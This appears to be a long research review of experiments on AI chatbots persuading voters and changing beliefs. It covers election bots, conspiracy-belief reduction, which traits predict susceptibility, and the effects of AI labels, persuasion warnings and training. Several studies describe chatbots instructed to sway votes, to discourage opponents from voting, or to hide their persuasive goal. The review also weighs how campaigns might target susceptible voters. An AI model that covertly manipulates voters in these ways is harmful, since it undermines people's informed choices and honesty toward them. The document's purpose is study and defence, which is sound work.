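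In the US experiment, however, stated votes changed about as much as ratings did. Each bot moved ratings by about 1.4 points, while Harris's share of stated votes rose by 2.1 percentage points and Trump's by 1.4. If everyone had moved the same short distance, Harris's gain would have required about 1.5% of the sample to start at each point near the middle, more than an even spread would give. But many Americans in the sample started at the very ends of the scale, so some people must have moved much further than average, unless most of the gain came from people who had planned to abstain or back a third party and did not need to cross the midpoint.

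Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, an extract from a news story, gives a rough idea of how many people changed their answers. One in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris bot, and the equivalent figure for the pro-Trump bot was one in 35. These figures fit the published results, because about half the sample had not chosen Harris, and one in 21 of them is a little over 2% of everyone. But people who "had not planned to vote for Harris" include those who were undecided or intended to stay at home, so the figure does not count only Trump voters who changed sides.

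The increase in stated votes was also no larger among opponents than among supporters. For the pro-Harris bot, the estimated difference in this increase between Harris and Trump supporters was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval of about two points either way. Lin and colleagues suggest that the bots won votes both by changing opponents' preferences and by making supporters who were unsure about voting more likely to vote.

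### Supporters became more likely to vote

The US experiment gives some support to the second part of that explanation. Participants rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Both candidates' supporters finished higher if they had talked to the bot backing their candidate rather than the opposing bot. The difference was 2.1 points for Harris supporters and 2.2 points for Trump supporters, and both intervals exclude zero.

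At least half of the supporters on each side had already put their chance of voting at 100, and the gap among them was less than one point. Among less certain supporters, the gap was 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 points for Trump supporters. Mobilisation therefore has a limit too, and a campaign's fairly obvious target here is people who already like the candidate but may not vote.

Lin and colleagues also told the bots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but those supporters remained about as likely to vote as before.

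The mobilising effect did not reappear in Canada, and in Poland it appeared for only one of the two candidates. Canadian supporters who were less than certain to vote did rise by more than five points after talking to their own candidate's bot, while those who had started at or near the top fell by about one point. However, ordinary drift toward the middle between the before and after measurements would produce both changes.

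Chatbots that asked people to sign real petitions also persuaded and mobilised different groups. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support a petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. They checked whether the limits of the attitude scale could explain this pattern and concluded that they could not. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible, since a supporter may never have been asked to sign, while an opponent who has become slightly less hostile still has no reason to sign.

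An experiment that measures only opinions will therefore make chatbots look ineffective with supporters, who may be the people a campaign can most easily get to act.

### Strongly held false beliefs

Belief in conspiracy theories is hard to change because believers have often heard the objections and have answers ready. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a chatbot durably reduced belief in such theories by about a fifth on average. Participants explained the theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the chatbot responded to that evidence. Lin and colleagues note that the method worked even on people whose beliefs seemed entrenched.

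In the later experiment by Costello and colleagues described above, the normal chatbot reduced conspiracy belief by 10.9 points, about as much as the ten-point shifts among opponents in the Canadian and Polish elections. Opponents are the right comparison because conspiracy believers all start out disagreeing with the chatbot.

Trust in machines does not seem to explain the result. According to Waldron, the chatbot's arguments also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

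Costello and colleagues showed in 2026 that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. But someone who has never thought much about a theory has no position to defend, so this result is weak evidence about whether commitment to a belief makes people harder to persuade.

### What party loyalty may still prevent

People's views on a conspiracy theory or a drug policy are rarely as central to their politics as their party is. The effects in the US presidential race could have been smaller because party loyalty limits persuasion, or equally because voters already knew a lot about the candidates. Lin and colleagues' experiments cannot separate these explanations because they did not include a little-known candidate from a major American party.

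The bots also changed feelings toward the parties in Canada and toward the candidates' voters in Poland. In Canada, people who talked to the pro-Poilievre bot felt 3.9 points warmer toward the Conservatives than people who talked to the pro-Carney bot, and 2.2 points cooler toward the Liberals. In Poland, the corresponding gaps were 5.1 points for Trzaskowski's voters and 4.5 for Nawrocki's. In the US, there was no detectable change in feelings toward the parties.

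The data are too imprecise to conclude that party loyalties are firmer in the US than in Canada. In Canada, feelings toward the parties shifted between a fifth and two-fifths as much as candidate preference. The same proportions in the US would give a gap of 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the US estimates have a margin of error of about one point.

Party loyalty might matter more if voters saw the chatbot as belonging to the other side. Lin and colleagues described theirs to US participants as a neutral AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to participants who had been led to see it as heavily partisan. A chatbot that carries a campaign's name may therefore do worse with the other party's voters than Lin and colleagues' bots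 did.

### Undecided and weakly attached voters

Campaigns care most about undecided voters, but none of these experiments was designed to recruit them. The closest group is the 193 people in Massachusetts without extreme views on psychedelics. They were clearly persuadable, but having a moderate opinion on a drug law is different from being undecided between two presidential candidates.

The candidate experiments provide only tentative evidence that weakly attached voters change their stated vote more easily. In the US, people who had named neither main candidate accounted for much of Harris's gain, and in Poland, the effects were larger for the runoff than for the first round. These voters need not be any more open to argument, because a small shift in opinion could be enough to change their answer.

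The US experiment had only 369 independents, too few to reliably detect a modest difference between them and partisans. Given the precision of the full sample, the gap between bots would need to be about 3.4 points larger among independents than among partisans for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would make independents more than twice as persuadable as everyone else. In Hewitt and colleagues' much larger archive of campaign adverts, effects were somewhat bigger among independents, but not close to double.

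Some undecided voters are torn between two candidates they know well, and others have paid no attention to the race. A chatbot could tell the second group a lot they don't know, but they are probably the least likely to start a conversation about politics or to vote afterwards.

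## Do education, knowledge and thinking style protect voters?

Little evidence suggests that education protects voters from a persuasive chatbot. People who enjoy thinking hard may be slightly more resistant, but that finding comes from puzzles about physics and probability, not political questions. People who already know an issue well may change their views less. None of these differences is large enough for a campaign to identify which voters would be easy to persuade.

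### Four traits that people confuse

Education is how much schooling someone has had, and political knowledge is how much they know about politics or the issue under discussion. Intelligence is the ability to reason and learn, and thinking style is how readily a person uses that ability. Persuasion researchers often measure thinking style as need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, using questionnaires that ask, for instance, whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones.

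These traits tend to go together, but there are many exceptions. An electrician who left school at sixteen may follow every parliamentary debate, a surgeon may not know the name of the local MP, and a gifted mathematician may find political argument tedious and avoid it.

If a message moved graduates less than other people, their education, knowledge or thinking style could be the reason. Party could also explain it, because graduates in many countries lean toward particular parties and may have started out further from the message's position. Randomly assigning messages does not solve this problem, because researchers cannot randomly assign who has a degree.

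### Receiving a message and yielding to it

The psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that a message changes someone's mind only if they receive it, meaning they notice and understand it, and then yield to it. The political scientist John Zaller applied a similar idea to elections in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they yield once they have received it.

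Political knowledge raises a voter's chance of receiving a message, because well-informed voters follow the news, but lowers the chance of yielding to it, because they know more counterarguments. The table gives an invented example.

| Political knowledge | Chance of receiving | Chance of yielding | Share moved in a campaign | Share moved if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
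| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In the campaign, moderately informed voters shift their views the most. The least informed would be easy to persuade but rarely hear the message, while the best informed hear nearly everything and reject most of it.

The last column, where the least informed people move most, is closer to a paid experiment, in which the researcher shows everyone the message. Experiments also tend to exclude the people who would be hardest to reach. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, ran contests between AI and human persuaders and excluded anyone who failed a check on how seriously they were engaging. Such an experiment mainly measures yielding, so it can correctly find that the least informed people are the most persuadable even if a real campaign would hardly affect them.

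Whether the middle group moves most depends on the numbers in the table. Voters in the top group are 1.8 times as likely to receive the message as those in the middle group, so they move less only if their chance of yielding is lower by more than that factor. In the table, their chance of yielding is one-fifth that of the middle group. If knowledge reduced yielding only slightly, the best-informed voters would move most because they hear the most.

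Zaller added that informed voters mainly resist messages that conflict with their existing leanings, because they recognise the conflict. A well-informed Democrat might reject most Republican arguments but readily accept Democratic ones. On this view, knowledge protects people only from chatbots that argue for the other side.

A chatbot might also narrow the difference in how well voters take in a message, because it can explain an unfamiliar term or restate a point more simply. This would help poorly informed voters most, but only those willing to talk to it.

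### Careful thinkers can be easier to persuade

By contrast, the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, predicts that people who are willing and able to think through a message will judge its arguments. The model calls this thinking "elaboration" and this path to persuasion the central route. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. Opinions formed by the central route should last longer.

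According to this model, careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Voters with a high need for cognition should therefore be harder to persuade with a slogan but easier to persuade with good evidence. Since chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts and arguments, they could affect these voters more than others.

Druckman describes an experiment in which Arceneaux and Vander Wielen gave people arguments about environmental policy and told them where the parties stood. People who thought harder followed the arguments, while those who made less effort followed their party. But on government health care, a more prominent issue, people who made little effort also followed the arguments. So a voter who usually follows their party may still listen to arguments about an issue that matters to them.

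It is unclear which route to persuasion chatbots mainly use. In one experiment on reasoning questions, Jones and colleagues compared the effect of a conversation with an LLM to that of a hint giving only the LLM's answer. When the LLM had been right before and participants knew it, they adopted its answer 67% of the time after a conversation and 25% after a hint. If people had just been deferring to a machine, the hint should have worked nearly as well.

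But people can use mental shortcuts in a conversation too. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, LLMs that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, and appeals to authority, another shortcut, were associated with failure in a simpler analysis. Shortcuts could also explain why chatbots that make more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, which doesn't require thinking about any of them.

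*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a more direct test, using six-turn conversations about immigration and schools that were meant to make people think harder than a single message would. In one version the chatbot argued its case, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a technique from therapy that draws out people's own doubts and experiences instead of presenting new arguments.

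Neither version clearly beat the single message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest, with no detectable effect on views about immigration. Each experiment had about 1,800 people, enough to reliably detect differences of around two points, so this kind of elaboration is unlikely to have a large benefit. However, typing six replies in a paid survey may not make someone think hard, and the experiments do not show whether people who habitually think hard respond differently.

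### Do good reasoners use their skill to defend their side?

Reasoning ability could make people more accurate, or better at defending what their side already believes. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, is the best-known proponent of the second view.

In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, Americans studied a table of results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. This means 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, although someone who looked only at the largest number would think the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

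Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on gun control and crime. Here, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited people's politics. Kahan concluded that they used their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic only when they disliked the obvious answer. If the same applies to chatbots, strong reasoners should be especially good at finding faults in a chatbot's case for a candidate they oppose.

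The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who later worked on the candidate experiments with Lin, argue that people fall for falsehoods mostly because they don't stop to think. They tested people with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Pennycook and Rand found that people who did well on these puzzles were better at telling true news headlines from false ones, even when the false headlines favoured their own party.

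Both findings can be right, because judging whether a headline is plausible is a different task from analysing a table that seems to contradict one's politics. But they lead to different predictions about chatbots. If Kahan is right, strong reasoners should resist the opposing side's chatbot whether or not its claims are true. If Pennycook and Rand are right, strong reasoners should accept true claims and resist false ones, whichever side the chatbot supports. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the accuracy of the claims and the side the chatbot supports, then compare strong and weak reasoners. Lin and colleagues varied the side but did not randomise accuracy.

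Resistance to a message does not prove that people are biased. Druckman points out that the message may have been weak or people may have had good reasons for their views, yet researchers often infer from a failed message that people are protecting their beliefs.

Suppose voters rate a candidate by averaging everything they know about the candidate, with each fact scored from 0 to 100. If a voter who knows ten facts averaging 40 hears five more averaging 70, their rating rises ten points, to 50. If a voter who already knows 45 facts averaging 40 hears the same five, their rating rises only three points, to 43. The second voter is harder to persuade but no more biased. A well-informed voter who resists a chatbot may likewise do so because they already know more about the candidate.

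### Thinking style gives a little protection

Jones and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on need for cognition and AI persuasion. In three of their experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire with ten subscales, each measuring a trait that other researchers have linked to persuadability.

The LLM was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade people for each additional standard deviation in their need for cognition. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly one to seven points. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits (p = 0.054). People's confidence also moved 3.6 points less toward the LLM's answer per standard deviation, and this result remained significant after the correction. None of the other nine traits had a result that remained significant.

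Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the LLM took effort, because participants had to follow fluent, information-heavy arguments and find their flaws. People who dislike that kind of work may have preferred to agree.

This evidence has limitations. The researchers had to pool three experiments because the questionnaire as a whole predicted persuasion weakly and inconsistently within each one. Participants also filled it in after their conversations, and some had just learned which of their answers were wrong. People who had repeatedly fallen for bad arguments might have been less willing to say they enjoy hard thinking. If so, being persuaded lowered their scores, rather than a low score predicting persuasion.

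All the participants in this analysis were undergraduates at one American university, so differences in schooling are unlikely to explain the result. However, the analysis provides little evidence about older or less educated people. A fourth experiment recruited adults with an average age of 37 but did not include the questionnaire.

The estimate also averages over conversations in which the LLM argued for the right answer and ones in which it argued for the wrong answer, so it cannot show whether people with a high need for cognition were better at spotting errors or just harder to persuade. Being harder to persuade would not be useful protection if they rejected good advice as often as bad.

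The bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies to politics. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well their findings would apply to subjects on which people hold strong views tied to their identity. Few people hold such views about the answer to a probability question. In an election, the same enjoyment of argument might help people recognize a misleading claim, as Pennycook and Rand would expect, or help them explain away a true one, as Kahan would expect.

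*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides better data, in a public collection of conversations that 770 Italian adults held with four LLMs once a week for four weeks. Participants answered six questions on need for cognition before each conversation, and the researchers recorded education separately, so others can study each trait while holding the other constant. One of the three topics was climate change, which is closer to politics than a physics puzzle is.

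However, these data may understate the influence of thinking style. Participants had to open each conversation with at least 50 words, complete ten turns and then write another 50 words about their views. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions. Those who dislike effortful thinking were probably among the first to leave. Participants also estimated for themselves how much the conversation had affected them, which may be less accurate than asking for their opinion before and after.

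### Knowledge of the issue matters more than general expertise

In the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 traits of the listener affected the AI's lead. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the listener's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue did. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

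This result measures the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect, so it doesn't show whether knowledge protected people against the AI. Suppose the AI moved less-informed people 14 points and better-informed people 12.4, while humans moved both groups seven. The AI's leads would be 7.0 and 5.4 points, and knowledge would have given some protection against it. But the leads would be the same if the AI moved both groups 13 points while humans moved less-informed people six and better-informed people 7.6. In that case, knowledge would have made people more receptive to humans without protecting them against the AI.

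The first possibility fits better with the evidence that AI persuades by supplying information, because someone who knows an issue well has already heard more of the facts. Even so, knowledge would make only a small difference. The AI moved people about 14 points on average, so even if the whole 1.6-point difference came from the AI's effect, less informed people would have moved only about an eighth more than better informed people.

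If knowledge reduces yielding this little, the least informed voters may not be the ones a campaign would move most. If the chances of yielding in the earlier table were 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44, with reception unchanged, the shares moved in a campaign would be 0.10, 0.24 and 0.40. The best-informed voters would move most because they are the most likely to receive the message. This is a rough illustration, since the contests were about policies and not candidates, but it shows that the people who are easiest to persuade in an experiment can differ from those most exposed to persuasion in an election.

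Jones and colleagues found that general expertise gave no protection. They asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those with higher ratings were more confident and more often right before the conversation, but the LLM persuaded them just as easily. In probability, participants with higher ratings were, if anything, easier to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts, who might be harder to persuade.

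Knowing the answer to the particular question helped more. Jones and colleagues fitted a model to data from all four experiments. It predicts that, among participants who started with the right answer, an LLM would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident to switch to the wrong one, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among participants who started with the wrong answer, the same increase in confidence reduced the LLM's predicted success only from 83% to 77%.

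Confidence protected correct answers more than wrong ones. If it only made people stubborn, it should have protected both about equally, so the difference suggests that people who were sure of a correct answer often had a good reason for it, which held up during the conversation. But confidence was not a reliable sign that an answer was right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

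This suggests that knowing a candidate's record on housing would help a voter resist a false claim about it, while general familiarity with politics might not. This is an extrapolation from physics and probability, but it agrees with Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about a less familiar candidate moved voters more.

Differences between topics also suggest that a voter's knowledge of the subject under discussion matters more than how well informed they are in general. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose policies that people rarely discuss, such as drug importation and pay for college athletes. A single AI-written message moved opinion by 9.7 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages about immigration and schools moved opinion by only 2.5 to 4 points,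 even though every participant received arguments against their own view or, if they had been neutral, for one side. The two studies used different scales, and Gallegos and colleagues had no neutral group, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

### Education may make little difference

Survey experiments done before chatbots found that education made little difference to how much people were persuaded. Druckman notes that Coppock's finding that Democrats and Republicans move in parallel also holds across levels of education. This is consistent with the reception and yielding model. If education mainly affects whether people come across a message and understand it, an experiment that delivers a clear message to everyone would remove much of education's influence.

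Evidence on chatbots is less direct. Lin and colleagues used a causal forest to look for differences between voters. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits participants by their traits to find groups with different treatment effects, then averages the results of many such attempts. It is good for finding possible patterns among many traits, but Lin and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, so any pattern would need confirmation in a new sample.

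Their experiments were also too small to detect a modest effect of education. Suppose half of the American sample had degrees. Based on the precision of the main result, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points between graduates and non-graduates in the gap between the opposing bots. The average gap was 2.9 points, so a difference of that size could mean a gap of 4.1 points among non-graduates and 1.7 among graduates. In Canada, the difference would have to be about 7.3 points. Finding no effect of education in these samples would therefore rule out only very large effects.

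The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, enough to detect a difference of about half a point between two equal groups under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table. But its finding that personalisation helps only slightly doesn't show whether education protects voters, because less educated people could be much easier to persuade even if the same arguments worked best on everyone.

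Gallegos and colleagues told some of their 1,601 participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The effect of the labels did not detectably vary with education or prior knowledge. This does not show that the message itself was equally persuasive to people with different levels of either. They also chose the sample size to detect a three-point difference between labels overall, so it was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size between subgroups.

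Intelligence is even harder to assess. Surveys are rarely long enough to include a proper test, so researchers often use education or a few puzzles instead. Puzzle scores reflect both ability and willingness to think, and education also reflects family income, age and opportunity, so neither can show whether intelligence itself protects voters from a chatbot.

### Could a campaign pick out a susceptible voter?

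A trait can have a real effect on average and still be nearly useless for identifying susceptible individuals. This example assumes that the estimate for need for cognition is correct and that the average person adopts the LLM's answer 70% of the time, which is close to the rate when LLMs argued against participants' initial answers. Someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition would then adopt the LLM's answer about 66% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below average would adopt it about 74% of the time.

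Given one person the LLM persuaded and one it did not, someone who knew only their need for cognition scores would correctly guess which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A campaign that approached only the lower-scoring half of voters would persuade about 73% of those it reached instead of 70%, but it would reach half as many people.

Campaigns also lack data on voters' knowledge and thinking style. Voter databases may contain an estimate of education, but not answers to need-for-cognition questionnaires or quizzes about housing policy. A chatbot could infer some of this from what a person types, but only after the person has agreed to talk to it.

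Combining traits might better predict which voters are susceptible. A voter who knows little about a candidate, has no strong opinion and dislikes effortful thinking could be much easier to persuade than average. But such a voter is also less likely to read several long replies from a chatbot, so a campaign would first have to get their attention.

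## Do age, trust in AI and warnings matter?

Neither age nor trust in AI reliably predicts which voters a chatbot will sway. In the candidate experiments, people who trusted AI shifted more in Canada and older people shifted less in Poland, but both results come from exploratory analysis and conflict with other studies. The evidence on warnings is clearer. Telling people they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference, but telling them it may be trying to persuade them roughly halves the chatbot's effect.

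### How the search for susceptible voters worked

Lin and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to analyze 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland. The traits included age, income, education, religious belief, political views, trust in AI and everyday use of AI.

The researchers first set some participants aside. The program splits the rest in two by one trait after another and keeps the split that produces the biggest difference in treatment effect. For example, the gap between the opposing bots might be 13 points among people who trust AI and seven among people who don't. The program then splits each of those groups again, perhaps by age, and continues until the groups are too small to split.

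The result is called a tree. A single tree picks up many chance patterns, so the program grows many trees, each from a different random part of the data, and averages their predictions. A trait ranks as more important the more often the trees split on it, though splits at different levels count differently. The researchers then use the participants they set aside to estimate how the effect changes with each important trait, holding the other traits at their middle values.

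In Canada, trust in AI was the top-ranked factor, and people who trusted AI more shifted their views more. Age ranked first in Poland, where older people shifted less.

These rankings are weak evidence, because some trait has to come first even if none of them matters. Lin and colleagues called a trait important if it scored above the average for all traits, and some traits will always do that. Age also tends to rank higher than gender because it has more possible values, which give the trees more places to split. Different traits came first in the two countries. A match would have been informative, because if no trait mattered and each was equally likely to come first, the same one would top both lists only about one time in twenty.

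As with education, the samples were too small to detect modest differences, so real moderators could easily have been missed or ranked in the wrong order.

Lin and colleagues added the forests while revising the paper. According to the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that the main text discussed them as if they confirmed a prediction. The published supplement labels them exploratory.

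### Are older people easier or harder to persuade?

The Polish result suggests that older voters are harder to persuade, but a direct comparison of age groups found signs of the opposite. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) studied 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants answered two versions of the trolley problem, which asked whether they would sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and answered again.

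In the switch version, 39% of the older people reversed their judgement, compared with 23% of the students. In the footbridge version, the figures were 41% and 32%. The overall age difference in reversals was not significant (p = 0.08). Older people's ratings moved significantly further than students' in the switch version, but not in the footbridge version.

Age may not be the reason. Only 12% of the older group had ever used an LLM, compared with 84% of the students, so the older people may have been responding to an impressive new technology. Nobody answered twice without seeing an argument, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds anyway. A 74-year-old has probably thought about politics for half a century but may never have considered a trolley problem, so age could make people's political views firmer without making them surer about an unfamiliar puzzle.

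Among the older participants, those who reversed their judgement in the footbridge version scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. The researchers found no such pattern in the switch version. The older group had an average IQ of 116 and nobody reported a history of dementia, so the study provides little evidence about voters with serious cognitive decline.

### Trust in AI may matter less than confidence in oneself

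In Tamura and colleagues' study, neither trust in AI nor previous use of LLMs predicted who reversed their judgement. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both versions, and people who had been less confident were more likely to do so in the switch version. Similarly, in the experiments on reasoning questions, confident people were less likely to be swayed, especially when their first answer was right.

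Low confidence doesn't explain why the older people moved more, because they started out more confident than the students. It is also unsurprising that unsure people change their answers more often, since they might do so without hearing any argument.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of trust. Tamura and colleagues calculate that it could reliably detect only differences as large as 50% of one group reversing and 78% of another. Other studies leave similar doubt:

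- *Personalized to Persuade* measured how far a conversation with an AI shifted people's confidence in experts. People who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but they were not detectably harder to persuade. Differences in trust also did not explain why some versions of the chatbot persuaded more than others.
- Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had chatbots ask people for money or recommend a hotel. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with 12% higher odds of doing what the chatbot wanted, but the interval runs from 10% lower to 39% higher.

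Orchinik and Rand (2026) note in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that people who distrusted AI changed their views less in the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories. Trust plausibly makes a modest difference. But a campaign could not find the most persuadable voters simply by targeting heavy AI users, because frequent LLM users in Canada and Poland did not change their views significantly more than other people.

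### Labels that say "AI" do almost nothing

If some voters defer to machines and others distrust them, telling people that an AI wrote a message should change its effect, and early research suggested that it would. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated AI sources as less competent, preferred vaccine messages from human authorities, and judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. These are opinions about messages, though, and people can dislike a message that still changes their minds.

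Gallegos and colleagues directly measured how much people changed their minds when a message had an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. The effect of the message differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with an interval of about two points either way. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human-expert label, which may be due to chance. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The AI label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

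Older participants responded about three points less well to the AI label than to the human label (interval 0.5 to 5.8). This was the only clear difference among the five traits that Gallegos and colleagues tested. Participants who saw the human label were told that an expert wrote the message, but a law that labels AI messages would leave human messages unlabelled, so the result is less relevant to labelling laws than it may seem.

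A July 2026 experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that labels don't matter more in a live conversation. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups, and everyone discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat moved 13.1. A planned test of whether these two shifts were practically the same ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points.

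Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI, even without the label. At least 98% of each group said so afterwards, and 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, the rule will do little to make chatbots less persuasive, though it may serve other purposes.

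### Warnings about persuasion work better

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its goal. People in this group moved 6.3 points. Compared with the label alone, adding the instructions reduced the effect by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3).

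People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not rush through the conversation, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues and did not detectably depend on whether people initially supported the policy.

A campaign that wants to deceive voters will not publish its chatbot's instructions, so Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that needs no cooperation from the campaign. They warned participants that LLMs can make honest mistakes, but that people can also instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may present information selectively.

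In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. For people who were also told which way the chatbot would argue, the reduction was 3.5 points. The difference between the two warnings was negligible, so people may need only a reminder that the chatbot could have an agenda.

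Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). The uncertainty is greater than that interval suggests, because the estimate depends on how they averaged the results. When they averaged in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. A quarter isn't a better estimate, because the two averages just weight the topics differently, but the true reduction could well be smaller than half.

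Two other problems could make the warning look less or more effective than it was. The chatbot argued against the starting position of everyone except people near the middle, so ordinary drift toward the middle of the scale counts as persuasion. A warning can't prevent that drift, so it may block a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages show. But people who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might be embarrassed to admit that it changed their minds, and this could account for part of the apparent protection.

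None of these experiments involved candidates. If a warning also halved the effect of the bots in the US candidate experiment, each bot would move people by about 0.7 points, roughly as much as a presidential advert did in 2020.

### Telling people that the AI favours the other party

Politicians often accuse AI companies of political bias, which works as a kind of warning. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such a warning on 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful while trying to persuade each person of the view held by most academic economists.

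Before the conversation, one group saw no notice and another read a neutral notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same text plus real details of political donations or statements by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and saw a real photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. The researchers chose the details and photographs according to each person's politics.

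| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The even-handed notice made almost no difference, although Orchinik and Rand's general warning succeeded. The notice described bias as a fault that designers were trying to fix, while the warning said that someone might be using the chatbot to manipulate people. Readers may take deliberate manipulation more seriously than a fault, but the topics also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

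The strongest warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34% dropped it entirely without a warning and 22% with one, according to the published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether the warnings worked better for some groups than others. They found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, or by strength of party loyalty, trust in AI or knowledge of the topic. Each comparison was imprecise, but nothing suggests that warnings protect only voters who were already suspicious.

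### Training people to understand AI

A lesson might protect people better than a warning that lasts a few seconds. Fan and colleagues built a tutorial in which people play the part of an LLM in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between replies, while learning how an LLM can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

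The tutorial reduced people's odds of complying with the chatbot by 42%. If half of the video group had complied, about 37% of the tutorial group would have, so the share of people complying would fall by less than 42%. The interval around that 37% runs from 26% to 49%, so the benefit could be very small.

Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference. The tutorial may have worked because it taught people about persuasion rather than how LLMs work. Nobody discussed politics, and each person talked to the chatbot soon after the tutorial, so the study cannot show whether a tutorial would protect a voter months later. There is currently no good evidence that training works better than a short warning.

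### Do warnings make people ignore the truth?

At least one kind of warning matters. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about political bias left people worse informed than they would otherwise have been. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it usually kept a mistaken belief.

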